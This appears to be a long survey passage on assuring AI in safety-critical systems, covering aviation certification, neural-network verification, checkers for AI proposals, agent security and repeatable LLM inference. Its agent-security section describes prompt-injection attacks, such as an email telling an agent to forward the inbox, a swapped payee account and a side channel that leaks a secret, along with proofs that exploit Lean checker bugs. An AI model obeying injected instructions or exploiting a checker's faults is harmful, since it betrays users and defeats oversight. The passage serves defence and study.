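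In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used several of EASA's objectives to analyse a drone that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates the drone's distance from the runway's centre line, and a simple controller steers. In a flight simulator, they compared two networks' estimates with the true position. One network had a slight bias when the drone was on one side of the line, and the other made large errors when the drone was far to the other side. The complete system still performed satisfactorily with both because the controller tolerated the errors, so the network's error rate alone can be a poor guide to danger. He and Schumann also found that one hand-made training set covered normal runs but left out cases in which the drone enters halfway along the runway.

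### From guidance to standards

EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product where the general rules leave a gap. On 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. A second notice will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules.

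Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, extending the guidance to new techniques and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. Because developers can't trace an output to the requirement that produced it, they rely on the operating domain instead, showing that the output arose in conditions for which they have evidence.

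The draft also contains a more controversial proposal. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. As the essay describes the proposal, an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, except where a failure could be catastrophic. This makes sense for a camera that warns pilots of nearby traffic, because if it misses an aircraft, the pilots can still look out of the window as they do today. The argument weakens if they come to rely on the camera and look out less, and EASA itself lists excessive trust among the problems of AI.

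Manufacturers are still waiting for the detailed industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. Later that year it aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) listed the standard as under development in its annual report that month, and the committee's web page, *WG-114*, still shows a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Guidance on use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027.

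The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to development assurance level C. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The committee presents the cap as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, so even the committee doesn't offer the standard for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. EASA told Halldale that it too will limit criticality at first. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for any safety-critical use.

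Two documents from international standards bodies take a similar approach outside aviation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. Developers can fill the gaps with additional methods for the second, but nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to road vehicles. It adds requirements for data, training and monitoring to the car industry's existing safety standards. Manufacturers who follow it also provide a structured argument that the AI is safe enough.

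### Proving what a network can do

Testing samples the operating domain, whereas formal verification covers some part of it completely. An engineer gives the network to a program called a verifier, along with a range of inputs and a property, such as "the output stays above 0.6". The verifier may prove the property for every input in the range, find an input that violates it, or stop without an answer.

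Most of the networks that engineers verify use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h - g$$

The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. The value of $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between $1.8 - 0.6 = 1.2$ and $2.2 - 0.4 = 1.8$, so $h$ lies in [1.2, 1.8]. Similarly, $g$ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. Subtracting the largest $g$ from the smallest $h$, and the smallest $g$ from the largest $h$, puts $y$ in [0.5, 1.5]. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that $y$ stays above 0.6.

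The trouble is that the method has forgotten that $h$ and $g$ share their inputs. The smallest $h$ requires $x_1 = 0.9$ and the largest $g$ requires $x_1 = 1.1$, which cannot both be true. A tighter method keeps the formulas. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so they change nothing, and

$$y = (2x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$$

The true range is therefore [0.7, 1.3], and the property holds.

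A verifier can also keep the simple method and split the input range. Cutting the range of $x_1$ in half raises the lower bound on $y$ to exactly 0.6, which is still slightly too low for the proof. With four equal slices, the lowest bound is 0.65, and the proof succeeds.

Larger networks are harder to verify mainly because many ReLUs can be on for some inputs and off for others. If $x_1$ could fall to 0.3, for example, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ would range from −0.3 to 0.7. The verifier would have to handle the on and off cases separately or enclose both in a looser bound. With 300 such ReLUs, there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them in groups, but the worst case is still exponential. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding errors on the aircraft's processor unless the verifier accounts for them.

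### ACAS Xu and what came after

The study that made the field well known concerned collision avoidance. ACAS X uses precalculated tables to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Werner and colleagues explain that these tables take up too much memory for much certified avionics hardware. For ACAS Xu, the version for drones, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables. Each had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone, and the two speeds. Each network scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

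In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a verifier they tested on these networks. For many of the networks, they proved that the network would not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They found counterexamples to other properties, and some checks ran out of time. The proofs covered every encounter within continuous ranges, which no finite number of simulations could cover.

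But verifying a few properties of a network does not show that the whole network is correct. Werner and colleagues note that neural networks alone cannot compress the ACAS X data without loss, and describe a hybrid design called Safety Net that also saves memory but ensures the compressed data remain correct. Its designers can compare the output with the right answers in the original table, which engineers of camera-based systems cannot do.

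Verifiers have since become far more capable. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its benchmarks have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million. This increase in size somewhat overstates the progress, because an ACAS Xu property can cover a whole class of encounters, whereas the VGG-16 properties covered only slight changes to particular images. In Issue 02 (2024), EASA likewise considered formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations.

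### Designing a component that engineers can verify

Before training, designers can make a network much easier to verify by keeping it small and giving it few inputs. Each additional ReLU can add another pair of cases to check. The number of inputs can matter even more. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into four slices gives 1,024 boxes, which a computer can check one by one. Cutting each pixel of a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image the same way would give $4^{10{,}000}$ boxes.

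A narrow operating domain makes verification easier for the same reason slicing did in the small example. Over a shorter range, the bounds are tighter and fewer ReLUs switch. Developers also need less data to cover a narrow domain. The weights have to stay fixed because a proof applies to only one set of weights, so engineers must run the verifier again after retraining.

A bounded output gives engineers a definite property to prove. With only five possible advisories, they can state which would be dangerous in a given encounter. A limiter like the one for speed can bound a continuous output such as a steering angle.

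SAE International and EUROCAE build this kind of boundary into their standard. They group one or more models with the data processing the models need, and treat the group as a single unit for assurance. Everything outside the unit stays under the existing standards for conventional software and hardware. Engineers have less to assure by the new methods when the unit is smaller.

Keeping the network small may move the difficult part of the job to the sensors. ACAS Xu needs only five numbers because other equipment has already located the approaching aircraft and estimated its speed. If that equipment reports 3,000 metres when the true distance is 1,000, even a perfectly verified network will give good advice for the wrong encounter. The approach works well when radar or satellite navigation can do the difficult part by well-understood means, but it does not make the runway camera any easier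 to verify.

### Robustness is not correct perception

Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to robustness research applies directly to image networks. Researchers most often verify a form of stability in these networks, which requires the label to stay the same for every image close to a given one. Suppose a verifier proves this for 100,000 photographs of pedestrians. A person in a wheelchair at dusk may resemble none of them, in which case the proofs do not apply. And if the network mistakes one of the photographed pedestrians for a lamp post, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake when the image is slightly noisier. Better verifiers cannot solve this, because engineers lack a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They could write useful properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs were already distances and speeds.

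EASA's defenders can reply that learning assurance includes other evidence besides robustness. Developers use independent test data to measure directly how often the network perceives correctly, then check whether sensor noise would make it less accurate. Monitoring can reject images unlike those in the data. Developers can also test perception in a simulator, as He and Schumann did. There they know the true position of everything and can see whether an error would steer the aircraft off course.

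This answers the objection only for conditions that the developers thought of. The bear classifier that relied on snow would pass its test if every bear in the training and test sets stood in snow, even if the two sets shared no photographs. EASA asks developers to look for such bias and to have experts review the domain, but it concedes that nobody can list all the possible backgrounds of an image. An error that depends on an unlisted background may therefore first appear in service.

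The case for learning assurance is therefore good where the inputs are few and physically meaningful, or where an occasional error is tolerable. It is much weaker for a camera that must never miss a pedestrian. In the example above, even a favourable test leaves an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, while aviation allows a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion hours. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

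He and Schumann use their analysis of the two taxiing networks to build a runtime monitor. When the network in control performs badly in the current conditions, the monitor checks whether the other would do better and switches to it if so. If neither is good enough, a conventional fallback takes over. Learning assurance thus identifies the conditions in which each network can be trusted, and the monitor limits the damage if a network fails in those conditions anyway.

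## Third view: let AI produce only what conventional software can check

The controller of a taxiing drone steers by whatever distance its network reports, so engineers have to establish how far they can trust the network. Supporters of the third view would avoid this question by having the AI only propose a plan, a program, a proof or a structured request. Conventional software then tests the proposal and acts on it only if it passes.

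With this arrangement, the argument for safety no longer depends on the AI. Let $x$ be the task, $y$ the proposal and $R(x,y)$ the requirement that the proposal must meet. Engineers have to prove one thing about the checker $C$:

$$C(x,y) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; R(x,y) \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

Like the proof about the speed limiter, this one covers every possible proposal, even one from an attacker, and it still holds when developers replace the model. Engineers can also rerun the tests that a proposal passed to explain why the system accepted it. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the AI will find an acceptable proposal in time, so the system needs a safe fallback.

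The idea is older than modern AI. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that a program's supplier should attach a proof that the program obeys the safety rules of the computer that will run it. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't need to trust the supplier.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Suppose a van has to deliver 15 parcels, each within a promised hour. It can visit the addresses in 15! orders, or about 1.3 trillion. If an AI proposes one of them, a checker only has to add up the driving times and compare each arrival time with the promised hour.

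The checker can do this because "every parcel arrives on time" is easy to test. It is much harder to confirm that a round is the shortest possible, or that the AI is right when it reports that no round can keep all the promises, because the checker would have to rule out all the alternatives. Engineers who take this approach therefore have to choose requirements the checker can test, and they often settle for a plan that is good enough.

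Sometimes the AI can supply evidence that makes a hard requirement checkable. For example, a control barrier filter needs a function $h$ that engineers find difficult to construct. An AI can search for one by any method, and a conventional solver can then test the candidate against the vehicle's equations. The test must cover every relevant state and may be slow, but engineers can run it before the vehicle enters service.

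Conventional software can rarely check perception this easily, because a checker, like a guard, would have to recognise pedestrians itself. The third view is therefore much stronger for planning, programming and office work than for interpreting a car's camera images.

### Proof checkers

The clearest example is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Its kernel, a comparatively small part of the software, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. To accept $a < c$, for instance, it might require proofs of $a < b$ and $b < c$ and the rule that combines them. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and however many attempts it took.

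On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some results without Lean code might have problems.

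This is weaker evidence for proof checking than it appears. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one of those. The better reason for confidence is that a wrong sign breaks a step of the proof, and the kernel rejects that step.

Checking can still take considerable effort. Anthropic, another AI company, produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. Xena reports that a first attempt to compile it on an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and that it compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena also describes running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

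The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because a fault in its kernel let a malicious program prove any statement, true or false. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they issued a fix one hour after receiving the report.

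An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this fault. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that an attacker could write a proof that exploits a separate fault in each checker. Kumar demonstrated this using a nanoda bug that its developers had only recently fixed. Using two checkers is therefore safer than using one, provided that users keep both up to date.

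Faults outside a proof checker's kernel can also make it accept an invalid proof. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function that extracts parts of text strings. Engineers who use a proof checker in a critical system must therefore examine more than its kernel. But the checker is a fixed program that they can inspect and repair, and each repair closes the fault for every later proof, an assurance they don't get from retraining a neural network to correct one mistake.

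### Agents that read untrusted text

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, an AI trained on huge amounts of text, chooses which tools to use for a task, such as tools for reading email, searching files or making payments. The model receives both the user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If someone emails the agent an instruction to forward the user's inbox, it may do so. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress against it in two and a half years.

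Conventional security engineering offers some protection. If a payment tool has a typed interface that accepts only a payee from a list and an amount in pounds, the model can't pass it a paragraph of instructions, but the model can still choose the wrong payee. Engineers apply the principle of least privilege by giving each part only the access it needs, so an agent that summarises email has no permission to send any. They can also keep the user's instructions apart from untrusted text, and use conventional code to check each tool call against a policy before running it.

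CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines all of these. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) contrasts CaMeL, which treats language models as untrusted parts of a secure system, with earlier attempts to make models police themselves.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

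1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program. It finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and fills in the account number and the amount.
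4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may see them. Anything it calculates from them inherits the labels.
5. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code examines the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in the invoice to forward the whole inbox. The attack fails because the program contains no forwarding step and the quarantined model cannot add one. The attacker might instead alter the account number. The program would then run as planned but pay the wrong person, so fixing the plan in advance is not enough. The labels allow a policy to catch this attack too, by requiring any account number from an email to match one the user has already saved.

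### What CaMeL costs, and what it leaves open

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the company SentinelAI, reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday office work and attacks them with prompt injections. This is an early result, and later accounts give a higher figure. Defences that enforce fixed rules on the flow of data have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by as much as 30%.

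Much of this loss comes from blocking harmless actions. By default, CaMeL rejects any tool call that uses untrusted data, even indirectly. A strict policy would block the plumber's payment even if the invoice were genuine, because the amount came from an email. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the rules to the risk. An agent could read a calendar after a basic check, move a file after the user confirms, and send money only after full checks and stronger approval. They also want to limit confirmations, since people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

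Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. In a company with hundreds of tools, these policies can easily become inconsistent.

CaMeL doesn't stop some attacks. It treats the user's own request as harmless, so a user who pastes in a malicious prompt defeats it at the first step. It also doesn't inspect the final text. If an assistant summarises a document that contains a false instruction, the summary may repeat it, and a person may follow it. A program can also leak secrets through its behaviour. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts a website as many times as the value of a secret number. No call contains the number, but the website's owner can count the visits. They suggest capping such loops or combining the calls into one.

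### Design patterns, and newer work

Willison also drew attention to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues. They start from the position that an agent should not be able to solve arbitrary tasks, and describe six ways to restrict it:

- *Action selector*: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
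- *Plan then execute*: the model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads untrusted text. The text can affect what a call contains but not which calls the agent makes.
- *Map-reduce*: a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. One malicious document cannot then influence how the agent reads the others.
- *Dual model*: one model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads it without access to tools.
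- *Code then execute*: the model writes a program, and conventional software runs it, as in CaMeL.
- *Context minimisation*: the software removes text that the model no longer needs. For example, it can turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before the model writes a reply.

These restrictions limit what an agent can do. A travel assistant built as an action selector can show or cancel a booking, and an attacker has almost no way to misuse it, but it cannot read a hotel's reply and change the plan accordingly. Fixing the plan in advance causes a similar problem, because the agent may not know which step should come next until it has read something.

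The result of a policy check can also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that the form is ready. Oma then edits a required field, but the record remains in the text that the agent sees. If the agent relies on that record, it may submit the edited form unchecked.

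Alglave and Cousot would therefore have the software check four things before each consequential step: the claim the step relies on, current evidence for that claim, the authority to act, and the change the step would make. Oma's edit would invalidate the earlier check as evidence, so the software would have to repeat it. Alglave and Cousot tested these rules on a small passport example in which the neural component could give different outputs for the same input. The people who build the application still have to supply the rules of passport renewal and the meaning of each message.

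Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, apply the same division of labour to engineering. In their company's system, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and established physics software makes the final decision. One task was to set up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes that were new to the system. The share of simulations that converged, or settled on a stable solution, rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 single attempts. This shows that an AI can be useful without having final authority. The convergence rate does not measure safety, because a simulation can converge on a wrong answer. Grosvenor and colleagues also describe parts of their nuclear reactor application as research targets.

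### Contracts between components

Engineers can rarely check a real system all at once because it has many components. Assume-guarantee contracts let them check it in parts. Each contract $(A, G)$ states what a component may assume about its surroundings, $A$, and what it must guarantee in return, $G$. The component satisfies the contract if $G$ holds whenever $A$ does.

Consider a delivery drone that flies beside a wall, whose position the drone's map gives exactly:

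- The navigation system assumes a good satellite signal and guarantees that the reported position is within 0.5 m of the true one.
- The planner, which may be an AI, guarantees that its path stays at least 2 m from the wall. A checker rejects any path that comes closer.
- The flight controller assumes wind below 8 m/s and guarantees that the reported position stays within 0.7 m of the path.

The drone's true distance from the wall is then at least

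$$2 - 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.8 \text{ m}$$

Engineers can work this out without knowing how the components operate. If they replace the planner, they only have to confirm that the checker still enforces the 2 m limit. Contracts also make accidents easier to explain. If the drone hits the wall, the logs should show which guarantee failed or which assumption no longer held.

Difficulties arise when two components depend on each other. Let $x$ and $y$ be warning signals, each of which is either 0 or 1. One component guarantees that $x = 0$ if $y = 0$, and the other guarantees that $y = 0$ if $x = 0$. It is tempting to conclude that both signals stay at 0, but both contracts also hold when $x$ and $y$ are both 1. The conclusion becomes valid if both signals start at 0 and each component's next output depends only on earlier signals:

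$$x_0 = y_0 = 0, \qquad y_n = 0 \Rightarrow x_{n+1} = 0, \qquad x_n = 0 \Rightarrow y_{n+1} = 0$$

By induction, both signals then remain at 0 forever. Timing is therefore part of the contract.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) extends this reasoning to layers of components that work at different speeds. Each component accepts only changes that respect its own rules, and a parent component allows a joint step only if all its children agree and the step satisfies the parent's rules. Gopinath proves in Lean that the whole system meets its specification if every part meets these local obligations. To use the result, engineers would also have to prove that the real software and its effects on the world match the model.

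A learned component is still hard to assure, even with a contract. If the drone found its position with a neural network and a camera, engineers could probably support the 0.5 m guarantee only with test statistics. The 0.8 m margin would then be no more reliable than those statistics. The contract at least specifies exactly what the tests have to establish.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of the third view would apply it to very capable AI that acts in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this version, which has three parts. A mathematical model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the AI's behaviour meets the specification. The paper calls the mathematical model a "world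 model". Unlike the world model in a self-driving car, which mainly records the car's surroundings, it predicts the consequences of actions.

The proof may allow a small probability of harm. If $\pi$ is the AI's plan and $\mathcal{W}$ is a set of models that might be true, a typical guarantee would be

$$P_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } W \in \mathcal{W}$$

Critics consider the programme speculative. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model and can give at best a rough guarantee about the physical world. An adequate model would also need detailed, current data about its starting conditions. These are serious obstacles to using proofs against the dangers that most concern supporters. To prove that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, scientists would need a far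 better model of the human body than any they have. Proving that an AI's advice will not destabilise a country would be even harder.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders accept that every guarantee holds only relative to a model, but point out that this is also true of bridges and aircraft. A model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. As with a guard, engineers can require the result to hold for every braking strength from a wet road to a dry one, though this means larger safety margins. Defenders also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs.

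In 2026 an AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which makes it much more plausible that machines can write the long proofs the verifier needs. The result is less relevant to the model of the world, because the theorem concerns only numbers and needs no measurements. The approach is already credible for a warehouse robot or a power converter, because engineers can model the physics of these systems with known margins. The critics' objection still holds for an AI with broad access to society, because nobody has built a suitable model or shown how to test one.

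### When the specification is wrong

A checker can test a proposal only against requirements that someone has written down. Suppose the assistant's payment policy allows up to £200 for each invoice from a saved payee. A dishonest plumber sends ten invoices for £200 each, and the user asks the assistant to pay everything the plumber has sent. Every payment passes the check, and the user loses £2,000. The code implements the policy correctly, and proving this would not have prevented the loss, because the policy limits each payment but not the total.

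The same problem arises in mathematics, where requirements are unusually precise. Xena gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is easy to miss but fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and someone will eventually find out why.

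A formal statement that is too easy to prove is dangerous because its proof can be correct but worthless. If a theorem begins "for every natural number $n$ with $n < 0$", the proof checker Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes the proofs.

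A proof may also establish less than a hasty reader expects. Among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary. OpenAI had never presented the code as a check of every main result.

Even an expert may struggle to read a long specification. The classification of finite simple groups is a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. In the company Axiom's Lean version, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. It calls the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the statement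 false. Engineers can rarely rely on this reasoning, because a weak safety requirement is usually easier to satisfy than a good one.

They do have other ways to find mistakes. They can give the checker proposals that they know to be dangerous and see whether it rejects them. They can prove simple consequences of the specification, and ask a second team to write its own version and compare the two. Gopinath also recommends specifying what the system must be able to do as well as what it may do:

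$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}$$

$L_{\text{system}}$ contains everything the system can do, $L_{\max}$ everything it is allowed to do, and $L_{\min}$ everything it must be able to do. $L_{\min}$ is needed because a drone that never takes off would satisfy every rule against collisions.

These methods find many errors, but they depend on someone thinking of the right test. A tester who attacked a program verified in Lean found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program ran on.

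## Fourth view: make the computing platform repeatable, timely and isolated

The proofs missed the memory fault in Lean's runtime because they assumed that the software beneath the program was correct. Guards, checkers and learned components also depend on the computer that runs them. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want engineers to make that computer predictable first. Otherwise, engineers may replay the inputs from an accident and see the system behave differently, and they can't promise that a brake command will arrive by its deadline. If the AI shares a computer with its guard, the AI's software may also use up processor time that the guard needs or overwrite the guard's memory.

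A guard can fail because of delay alone. In the earlier example of a car approaching an obstacle on a dry road, if other software delayed the guard by half a second, the car would hit the obstacle at about 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) instead of stopping safely. The proof about the guard's logic would still be valid, but its assumption that the guard runs on time would be false.

### Why fixed weights can give varying answers

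A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. Operators often let the software choose at random among the high-scoring tokens, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the top one. Even at this setting, commercial services often give different replies to the same question, although a model with fixed weights should give the same reply every time.

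The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16, so

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

In the second sum, the computer would need 20 digits to store $-10^{20} + 1$ exactly, so it rounds the result back to $-10^{20}$ and the 1 disappears. The order of addition therefore matters. Language models often use formats with only two or three significant digits, so this happens with numbers of ordinary size too. With three digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total of 1,008 then rounds to 1,010.

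*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that parallel scheduling rarely causes changes in the order of addition when a model answers questions. Many engineers used to blame scheduling because a graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core happens to be fastest. Modern software for running language models almost never adds numbers that way. If a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, it gives exactly the same result every time.

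The main cause is that batch size varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest way to do the arithmetic for a batch of that size. When there are few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores. This changes the order of addition and hence the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the change in rounding can decide which one the model chooses, and all later text builds on that choice.

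Lee's point about inputs applies here. The server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but not for a single user, who can't see the other requests.

Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so the first divergence was harmless, but the same mechanism could also cause harmful ones.

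### Making the answers repeat

The remedy is batch-invariant computation, which does the sums for each request in the same order whatever else the server is processing. Ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four groups of 250 to use four cores, and into fewer groups at other times. A batch-invariant routine always starts a new group after 256 terms, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232. With such routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

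Repeatability made the software slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved routine took 42. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, soon added repeatable modes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that SGLang reduced the overhead from about 61.5% to about 34%.

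Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-42* that this slows everyone on the server even if only one user needs repeatable answers. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes the recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

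Other researchers keep the shape of the batch constant, so that the software does not change its arithmetic to suit a new shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding batches. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that fixing the shape added 5.4% to 6.9% to response times, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled them.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the fast routines and fix how the software chooses between them. They found that a change in load alone altered standard SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With Detent tuned for each load, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and built batch-invariant routines into both the training and the operation of its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead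 as minimal. These figures come from different models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they undermine the argument that repeatability must take up a large share of a server's capacity.

The existing deterministic modes may not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines deterministic inference strictly. On a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. Changes in batch size can make the scores differ, and so can splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words.

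vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test on a Llama model, but none of the four repeatable configurations of vLLM and SGLang passed them all on a Gemma model. One test compared the scores from writing a reply token by token with those from reading the same text in a single pass. With one of its settings, vLLM's mode produced matching scores in only 5 of 384 cases, no better than the standard software. Qin and colleagues don't necessarily regard these mismatches as bugs, since the modes may still suit their intended use.

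Their own system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved by machine that it is deterministic. One proof shows that scheduling and stored results never change what a calculation receives, and the other shows that each GPU routine performs the same operations in the same order. Both proofs rely on the compiler that translates the routines for the GPU. Vosti was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the standard software.

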